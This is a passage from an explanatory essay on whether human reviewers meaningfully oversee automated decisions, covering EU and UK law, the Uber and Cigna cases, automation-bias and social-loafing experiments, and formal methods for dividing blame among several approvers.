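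The second approval therefore didn't help Uber, because it couldn't show what either employee had done. The court found only that Uber had failed to prove that the employees hadn't ignored the files, not that they had ignored them. Holding missing records against the company is fair in a dispute with a driver, since the company controls the records, but holding them against a reviewer in a dispute with the company would be unfair, since the reviewer may have checked the file carefully and had nowhere to write it down.

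WageIndicator reports that on the same day the court ruled on a claim against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers wanted to see data that included their "fraud probability score". The court treated the calculation of such scores as an automated decision, eight months before a similar ruling on credit scores in the SCHUFA judgment.

Some decisions have no reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions about drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, says in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or deactivated them for low ratings.

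Uber disputes part of this. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and only 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. For permanent deactivations, the two sides disagree about whether a person made the decision at all. That is easier to establish from a log than whether a person thought about the decision.

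### The UK test

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, though ministers can add detail through regulations.

It also makes solely automated decisions easier to justify than in the EU. An organisation can generally take them if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information, so a British agency deciding on a disability benefit would still have a strong reason to prove that its reviewers contributed to the decision.

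The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives more practical advice. Under its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the Act, reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority to go against it. These criteria are close to the European guidelines, and the team leader's approval would fail on nearly every point except authority.

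### What the AI Act will add

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a court can examine whether a person was really involved in a decision after it has been made. The EU's AI Act is meant to make real involvement possible beforehand, by placing duties on both the companies that build high-risk systems and the organisations that use them.

Article 14 is mainly for the builders. They must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

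- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets no minimum time per decision, though a benefits agency would struggle to argue that it had supported a caseworker who had two minutes per file.

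Under Article 14(5), if a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. The Act's preamble suggests that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. The Uber ruling shows the risk in that, because Uber also required two people to agree, and this didn't convince the appeal court that either had looked properly.

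These duties don't apply yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Omnibus amendments, which entered into force in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, recruitment and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, someone who lost a benefit because a reviewer didn't read their file would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

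### What time records can prove

The best-known evidence of rubber-stamping comes from ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). It reported that doctors employed by Cigna, an American health insurer, rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software flagged claims where the treatment didn't match a list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis, and the doctors then signed the rejections.

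At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the average is strong evidence that the doctors didn't read most of the files. It doesn't show how long any particular claim took. A doctor who signs 50 rejections with one click brings the average down, but may have spent ten minutes on another claim that looked odd.

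Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for routine procedures and takes place after patients have been treated. If the software only compares two codes, a doctor may have little to judge. But that is a reason to tell patients that software rejected their claims, rather than to put a doctor's name on the rejections. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a class action over the process go ahead.

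A time record can rule out a proper review when the time is shorter than any proper review could take, but it can't prove that one took place. A file may stay open for 20 minutes while the reviewer is at lunch. A short time can also mislead if the reviewer read the documents the day before, discussed the case with a colleague, or had a paper copy.

Average review times can also mislead, because a sensible reviewer doesn't divide her time equally. The caseworker had 360 minutes for 180 files. If she had spent one minute on each of 170 simple files, she would have had 19 minutes for each of the other ten. A manager who saw only the one-minute approvals might conclude that she was careless, when she was saving time for the cases that needed it.

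In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the families rely on a different number, a 90% error rate that they attribute to the company's algorithm, nH Predict. Killoran and Park report that the families also allege the company counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The complaint derives the 90% from denials that were reversed on appeal, so it is a poor estimate of the error rate across all denials.

Suppose the company denies 1,000 claims, ten patients appeal and nine of them win. Nine denials were wrong and one was right, but nobody has tested the other 990, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate may be well below 90%, but some patients with strong cases will have been too ill to appeal.

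The reversals are reason to suspect the denials, but they don't show how UnitedHealth's human reviewers worked. If the families could prove that most of the algorithm's recommendations were wrong and that reviewers accepted almost all of them anyway, it would be hard to believe the reviewers used their own judgement. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those based on the patients' insurance contracts proceed. The case was still open in April 2026, when Killoran and Park published their article.

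### Why a low refusal rate proves nothing by itself

A reviewer who has never refused a recommendation looks suspicious, but an accurate tool gives a reviewer little to refuse. Suppose the system is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer refuses a share c of its wrong recommendations and a share f of its right ones. The refusal rate is then

e × c + (1 − e) × f

In the agency's tests, each reviewer caught 70% of the planted errors, so c is 0.7. If reviewers never refuse a correct recommendation and the system is wrong once in a hundred files, a careful reviewer will refuse 0.7% of files. If errors occur at random, she has a 28% chance of refusing none in a day of 180 files.

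If the system is wrong once in a thousand files, she has about an even chance of refusing none of her next 1,000. Her record would then be identical to that of someone who never opens a file. She would have to approve about 4,300 files in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 5%, or about 430 with the less accurate system. An organisation therefore can't interpret a refusal rate unless it has an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong.

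A high refusal rate isn't proof of diligence either. Someone who refuses one file in twenty at random has a refusal rate seven times that of the careful reviewer and catches only 5% of the errors. If managers reward refusals, they should expect more random ones.

Managers can also push the refusal rate down. The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes an intermediary that decides insurance claims and tells its assessors not to favour policyholders too often. Its assessors could read every claim carefully and still overturn very few of the algorithm's rejections because they are following that instruction. The low refusal rate would then be evidence about the intermediary, not about how carefully the assessors read.

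The EDPS checklist suggests tracking both how often reviewers override the system and how many of its errors they detect. The second measure is much more useful, and planting errors is a good way to measure it. If an agency plants 20 errors, a reviewer who catches 70% will find about 14, and a reviewer who approves everything will find none. But reviewers may be more careful if they know they are being tested. The agency's tests show that the team leader could catch errors, which makes it harder to plead incompetence, but they don't show that the team leader normally tried.

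### Opened files and written reasons

A record that a reviewer never opened a file is better evidence than a refusal rate because it concerns the decision in dispute. It is the best evidence against the team leader. Before relying on it, the agency should check whether the approval screen showed a summary of the case and whether the log reliably records when somebody opens a file. If the summary contained both birth dates, the team leader could have checked them without opening the file.

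Failing to open a file is stronger evidence of a rubber stamp than opening it is of a real review. An investigator who had only a log of opening times and approvals would probably judge the quality officer's record the best of the three, even though the officer knowingly let a fault through. The team leader's record would look bad, and the caseworker's would look hurried.

A written reason that mentions a specific fact from the file is good evidence that the reviewer looked at it, while "recommendation appropriate" could be written about any file. Reasons written at the time of approval are stronger evidence than those written after an investigation has started, because by then the reviewer has had a chance to read the file properly.

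If reviewers must give written reasons only for rejecting an AI's decision, approving it becomes the easy option. Some good reasons for rejecting a decision are also hard to put into words. The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes an assessor who interviews a job applicant and concludes that they lack leadership qualities, but starts to doubt this because an algorithm has scored the applicant's cover letter 9 for leadership. The score looks more precise than the assessor's impression, even though it is based only on a letter and the assessor has met the applicant.

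An agency could instead ask for one short, checkable fact with every approval or refusal. It would also have to set quotas that leave time for this, or the requirement would only add typing. In the benefit case, the agency could have required each reviewer to enter the claimant's date of birth from both the application form and the system's record. The team leader would have had to open the file, and the quality officer would have had to report the mismatch or enter a false date.

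## How many AI errors reviewers catch, alone and together

A reviewer who reads a file carefully can still approve a wrong recommendation. Whether the reviewer is at fault depends partly on whether other careful people would have caught the error in the same conditions. Psychologists and medical researchers have measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes, and the rates vary widely with the task, the person's experience and whether someone else is also checking.

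### Following bad advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as the caseworker did when she approved stopping the benefit. An omission error is missing something because the machine didn't flag it. For example, if the agency's system also flagged claimants who receive too little but failed to flag one, a caseworker who opened only the flagged files would miss that underpayment.

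The machine contributes to omission errors, even though they can look like ordinary inattention. *Automation*, a NASA-funded report, compared how people handled the same events with and without an automated aid, and concluded that the aid caused the omission errors. When the aid made no errors, people who had it responded correctly 88.67% of the time, compared with 83.68% for people without it. An organisation can therefore make fewer mistakes overall after introducing a system, even though its staff now miss things they would once have noticed.

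The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. This is some evidence that requiring written reasons only for refusals encourages approvals. People also defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education.

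### What one reviewer catches

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but still rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

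In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel), once with AI and once without. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. These false alarms strongly influenced inexperienced readers, but very experienced readers rated as many of the scans with false alarms normal as they had without AI.

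| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly with a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

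Human oversight worked for the very experienced readers of brain scans, though each figure in those two columns rests on only 30 ratings. In the mammography experiment, a radiologist who followed a wrong suggestion did what most of her peers did, so it is hard to call her careless. Experience made a large difference in both experiments, so it would make more sense to ask a hospital why it let an inexperienced radiologist check the system alone.

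The mammography percentages don't apply directly to hospitals, where the real figures could be better or worse. The AI product was simulated, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. Radiologists who met that many errors at work would learn to distrust the tool, but they might be even less suspicious of one that was wrong only once a month than they were in the study.

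It can also be hard to tell whether the AI misled someone or they would have made the same mistake anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents received some wrong interpretations from a large language model. The researchers counted a response as automation bias if it matched the wrong interpretation, even if the resident would have made the same mistake without the AI.

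In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts moved their estimate to the AI's side of an important threshold, 25%, only 67 times. Of these revisions, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments. The share of wrong suggestions that misled the experts must be higher, because the AI was right in some of the assessments. Still, the experts mostly kept to their own view. Time pressure didn't make them give in more often, though it seems to have made their estimates less accurate when they did. The lack of an increase is mildly encouraging for reviewers with quotas, but most reviewers see the recommendation first, so they have no earlier judgement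 of their own to defend.

Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from studies of people with little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine studies recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field.

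If experts resist bad advice better on familiar work, a professional reviewer who accepts an obvious error has less of an excuse than a Mechanical Turk worker. But a caseworker who has to clear 180 files tries to finish as many tasks as possible, as Mechanical Turk workers do, so an agency can hire experts and still give them a reason to work carelessly.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial with real patients, the researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying its assessments, but it doesn't show how many errors the chatbot made or how many of them the doctors caught.

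### Professionals and discriminatory recommendations

Recruiters and bankers may ignore an AI system's advice and still fail to correct its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. About a third decided alone. Another third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

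The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The discriminatory AI still changed whom the professionals chose. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory AI discriminated against women. Reviewers who often override a system may therefore still pass on its bias. They may also add their own, as some of these professionals did when they overrode the fair AI to choose the type of applicant they preferred.

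The screen showed no obvious error like mismatched birth dates. A professional might have had a respectable reason each time they chose a man over an equally good woman, and the discrimination would show only across many choices. That makes it hard to blame anyone for a particular approval. The employer can notice the problem more easily than the reviewer because it can compare outcomes across all applicants.

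Some of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents the study to policymakers, recommends writing clearer guidelines on overriding the AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The experiment dates from 2023 and used a fairly simple statistical model, so people might respond differently to a chatbot that generates fluent arguments for its choice.

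HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants followed biased AI recommendations. They chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Bias dropped by 13% when participants took an implicit association test, which measures people's automatic associations with groups such as races.

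### Why a second reviewer may add little

Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily catch more errors. In Skitka, Mosier and colleagues' *Automation bias and errors* (2000), two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid didn't flag (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because it is easier to question advice than to notice that some is missing.

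The most likely explanation is social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task when sharing it than when doing it alone. People work harder when they expect their own effort to make a difference. They loaf more if nobody can tell who did what, if the task seems unimportant, if a colleague is doing it well, or if several people are doing the same thing. Three reviewers who approve the same file are all doing the same thing, and if the organisation looks only at the final decision, often nobody can tell who did what.

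Skitka and colleagues didn't measure how much each person checked, so they couldn't tell whether crew members were loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). They asked 36 people, nearly all students, to run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One task was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data, up to 144 times. Some worked alone. Others had a partner at the next workstation who had the same diagnoses to check, and a check by either person counted for both.

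People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Two partners together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. The experiment had only 36 participants, so it can't rule out a modest advantage for pairs. But most of the measured advantage disappeared during the session, because people working alone began to check more and people with a partner slightly less.

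If each partner had skipped checks at random, a pair would have covered about 119 diagnoses. The real pairs covered slightly more, so partners weren't skipping the same diagnoses. A pair did little better than one person because each partner checked fewer diagnoses than a person working alone.

The researchers also cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan. If each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger teams can be less reliable. An organisation that responds to every mistake by adding another approval could eventually make its decisions worse.

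Expecting individual feedback can keep people from loafing when they share a monitoring task. In Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which covers two experiments, people who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and two partners together did no better than one person. Those who shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. The prospect of individual feedback also reduced loafing in the earlier *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013).

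An agency that never tells its reviewers how well each of them checks should therefore expect them to check less. This reduces the reviewers' blame only slightly, because people who loaf can still check properly, as the participants who expected feedback did. But feedback is easy to give, and an agency that relies on three approvals without giving it shares the blame for the errors reviewers miss.

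### Looking without seeing

People may also loaf when the other checker is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to find defects in 320 blurred images of circuit boards by moving a small window over each image to see its parts clearly. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with the defects marked. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five.

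Among the 42 participants in the analysis, people working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects. People working after the robot found an average of 3.30, so they missed more than twice as many.

Yet both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each board and spent about the same time on it. Both also reported trying hard and feeling responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in. Researchers have also observed this in pilots monitoring their instruments.

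A reviewer whose attention has slipped might not know it. She could open a file, scroll through every page, take as long as a careful colleague and honestly say that she did her best, and the log would match her account. She deserves less blame than someone who decides not to bother, even if they both approve the same wrong decision.

The experiment was small, and social loafing may not be the right explanation. People may instead have stopped expecting the robot to miss anything after a long run without errors. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use "algorithmic loafing" for cases where people follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to analyse them. A reviewer's blame depends on whether she could have noticed that she was trusting the robot too much or leaving the work to it, and depends little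 on which of the two she was doing.

Cymek and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey that resembles a chain of approvals more closely. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no errors checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. If the same happens in a benefits agency, a team leader will check the most reliable caseworker's decisions least carefully. That trust would be reasonable up to a point, but it defeats the purpose of the second approval.

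These experiments used simple automation or a robot whose inspections were faked. Studies in which several people review the output of a real AI system seem to be much rarer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied radiologists who double-read mammograms and held consensus discussions, first without a commercial AI system and then, after a six-week break, with it. Half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The study aimed to measure how the AI and the high cancer rate affected the radiologists, so it is weak evidence of how much a second reader adds.

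### When all three reviewers miss an error

In the benefit agency's tests, each of the three reviewers caught 70% of the planted errors and missed 30%. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A manager who saw that figure might think a target of 180 files a day was safe.

The agency tested each reviewer alone, but reviewers may check less carefully when they share the work. If sharing reduced their catch rate by a quarter, as it did in Cymek's 2018 experiments, each reviewer would catch 52.5% of errors instead of 70%. All three would then miss 0.475 × 0.475 × 0.475, or 10.7%, of errors, about four times the 2.7% they would miss at the original rate.

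Reviewers may also miss the same errors. Suppose that 20% of errors are invisible to everyone, for instance because all three reviewers read the same misleading AI summary. If each reviewer catches 87.5% of the remaining errors, each still catches 70% overall, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But the chance that all three miss an error is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2%

Each reviewer is exactly as good as before, and more than seven times as many errors get past all three.

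| Number of reviewers | Errors that everyone misses if reviewers err independently | Errors that everyone misses if 20% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Adding more reviewers barely helps catch invisible errors. Giving one of the three reviewers different information would help more. Suppose the quality officer worked from the original documents instead of the summary and caught 70% of errors of every kind. The share of errors that all three miss would then fall to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.125² × 0.3, or 6.4%, even though no reviewer's overall catch rate had improved.

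The agency could find out how often its reviewers miss the same errors by planting the same 100 errors in all three reviewers' files. About three errors should get past everyone if the reviewers err independently, and about 20 should if 20% of errors are invisible to all of them. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because testers who only changed figures on a form that everyone reads would not discover that the AI summary was misleading.

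Suppose an investigator knows only that three reviewers looked at a file and all missed the error. In the model with invisible errors, all three reviewers miss 20.2% of errors. Errors that nobody could see account for 20 of those 20.2 percentage points, or about 99% of the errors that all three missed. The investigator would have little reason to think that any reviewer had been careless, and no reason to single one out. The substitution test is used to judge whether a comparable colleague would have made the same mistake, and here one almost certainly would have.

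The 99% figure assumes that a fifth of errors are invisible, which the investigator would have to justify. If no errors were invisible and the reviewers erred independently, each of the three could have caught the error. But each reviewer misses three errors in ten even at their normal best on a test, so one miss would still be weak evidence of carelessness.

Evidence of what each person did can overturn the presumption that nobody was careless. The calculation assumes that all three reviewers looked at the file, but the team leader in the benefit case didn't open it and would have missed the error however obvious it was. The quality officer noticed the mismatched birth dates, so the error was detectable. The calculation doesn't excuse the officer either, because it concerns people who missed an error.

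The caseworker can't claim that the mismatch was invisible either, unless the quality officer's screen showed something hers didn't. But even in the model, a reviewer misses one in eight visible errors, and the caseworker probably misses more than that in a normal working day if the agency's tests gave her more than two minutes a file. This miss alone therefore doesn't show that she was careless.

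## How to divide blame among several people who approved

In the benefit case, three reviewers approved the same wrong decision, and at least one manager made the mistake more likely. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this kind of situation the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard even in principle to tell who is morally responsible for it. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the whole group. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and did so willingly.

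Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the usual ways of assigning blame. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" tends to suffer few consequences, and people often stop looking for anyone else to blame. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

Thompson suggests describing the failure more narrowly. It may be impossible to find one person who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but possible to find the people who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. In the benefit case, many people helped cause the claimant's loss of income, but only the team leader approved the file without opening it. Thompson, who cites Mark Bovens (1998) among others, thinks individuals in large organisations remain responsible more often than people assume.

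He concedes that some of the problem remains, because the harm can be far greater than what the individuals involved could reasonably answer for. He proposes appointing particular people to monitor how the organisation works and fix its defects, so that it is clear whom to blame next time.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also think that theorists have been too quick to conclude that nobody in a group is responsible. In another paper, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of it. The benefit case looks like fragmented responsibility, since the manager is responsible for the rush, the team leader for the missing check, and the quality officer for letting a known fault through.

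### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that a person is no less responsible for an outcome simply because other people are responsible for it too. He rejected the idea, often implied when people talk about sharing blame, that there is a fixed amount of it and each person's portion shrinks as more people join in.

Suppose the team leader had been the only reviewer and had approved the decision without opening the file. If blame were a fixed total, adding two colleagues who did the same would cut the team leader's blame by two-thirds, even though the team leader had acted no differently. People could even make themselves less blameworthy by recruiting accomplices. This objection to a fixed total seems hard to answer.

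Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, attacked the same idea, which he called the "share-of-the-total" view. In one of his examples, retold in Philosophy Now, you and three other people can save 100 lives, but only if all four of you take part. You could instead go elsewhere and save 50 people on your own. If you count only your share of the joint rescue, it comes to 25 lives, so you should go elsewhere, but then the 100 people die. Parfit argued that you should instead ask what difference your choice makes.

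The opposing view, that each contributor can be fully to blame, has its own problem because it can extend full blame to too many people. Indiana University's *Who is responsible* sets out the view's reasoning. When two people kill someone together, each relies on the other's contribution, much as someone who pushes a victim off a cliff relies on gravity. If we treat the other person's contribution as part of the background, each is as responsible as a lone killer. But the same reasoning applies to everyone who throws a stone in a crowd of hundreds, and in a benefits agency it might apply to the technician who installed the software.

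The best reply is that each contributor can be fully to blame, but needn't be. The technician is less to blame if they knew nothing about the error or contributed very little to it, but not just because other people were involved. This seems right for blame, but not for compensation. If the claimant lost £3,000, the agency and its staff owe £3,000 in total, however many people were at fault.

Parfit advises asking what difference a choice makes, but if a panel of three decides by majority and all three approve, no single reviewer's approval made a difference. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Eggleston's objection that this commits Parfit to saying that merely taking part can matter, which conflicts with his reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view. Whoever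 is right about Parfit, it would be absurd to excuse three careless reviewers because no single approval was decisive.

### Scoring an approval by how much depended on it

Some computer scientists have tried to measure responsibility without requiring that a person was pivotal. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, ask how close the person came to it. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that would have made the person pivotal. The person's degree of responsibility is then

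1 / (k + 1)

Someone who was already pivotal has a k of 0 and scores 1, while anyone who didn't help cause the outcome scores 0. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election with 11 voters. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's six voters scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before any one voter could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

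When three reviewers all approve a decision, their scores depend on the approval rule. If any refusal stops the decision, each reviewer could have stopped it alone, so each scores 1. If a majority decides, a reviewer could have stopped it only if one colleague had also refused, so each scores 1/2. If one approval is enough, both colleagues would also have had to refuse, so each scores 1/3. The scores add up to 3, 1.5 and 1 respectively, so the total depends on the rule.

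Some philosophers would rank these cases differently. When one approval is enough, each reviewer's approval would have stopped the benefit on its own, just as an assassin's bullet would have killed the victim without anyone's help. When all three must approve, each reviewer did only part of what was necessary. Both ways of thinking about causes are natural, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which reviewers are more responsible.

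A reviewer's score can also change when their conduct doesn't. Under majority rule, if one of the three refuses to approve, each of the other two becomes pivotal, and their scores rise from 1/2 to 1. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

### Dividing a fixed total

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the benefits of cooperation, does assume a fixed total. Imagine that the three reviewers change their approvals to refusals one at a time, in a random order. At some point, one of these refusals saves the benefit, and the reviewer who made it gets all the blame for that order. Each reviewer's Shapley value is their average over all the possible orders. In symbols, reviewer i's share is the sum, over every group S of the other reviewers, of

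[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of reviewers, |S| is the number in the group, and v is 1 if a group would have saved the benefit by all refusing and 0 if not.

Three reviewers can refuse in six orders. The decisive refusal is the first if any refusal stops the decision, the second if a majority decides, and the third if one approval is enough. Each reviewer comes first, second and third in two orders each, so each gets 1/3 of the blame under all three rules.

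The Shapley value is more informative when reviewers have different powers. Suppose the caseworker could block the decision alone, but the team leader and the quality officer could block it only together. Of the six orders in which the three could refuse, the caseworker's refusal is decisive in four, the team leader's in one and the quality officer's in one. The caseworker therefore gets 2/3 of the blame and the other two get 1/6 each. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the caseworker 1 and the other two 1/2 each.

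Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. They rely on an earlier proof that no other method meets three conditions:

- The members' shares add up to the group's total.
- Swapping people's names makes no difference.
- Someone who adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another gets at least as large a share.

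Anyone who agrees with Zimmerman will reject the condition that shares of blame must add up to a total. Friedenberg and Halpern mention another critic, Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be divided among them.

The Banzhaf index is a similar measure that gives equal weight to every possible group of colleagues. For three reviewers who all approve, each reviewer's scores are as follows.

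| Rule | Was the reviewer pivotal? | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley value | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any refusal stops it | Yes | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Majority decides | No | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| One approval is enough | No | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The Banzhaf scores add up to 1.5 under majority rule, which is more than the whole harm. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) reports the same kind of excess in a simulation with four agents. It also proves that no method can simultaneously distribute all the blame, treat equal contributors equally, give no blame to people who contributed nothing, and never give someone more blame for performing better.

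The Shapley value fails the last of these requirements. In another of their simulations, one agent steered and a second, much like a reviewer checking an AI system, could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under the Shapley value, the second agent didn't receive the least blame when it made the best use of its power to override. An employer who scored reviewers this way could reward worse oversight.

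Triantafyllou and colleagues add the principle that nobody should receive more blame just because the investigator doesn't know exactly what that person did. They call it Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Following the principle leaves some blame unassigned, which seems acceptable for a benefits agency whose logs don't show what each reviewer read.

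Their paper measures how far a team falls short of its best average performance, but an agency usually wants to know about one decision. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies similar ideas to specific events in a series of decisions.

### What the reviewer believed

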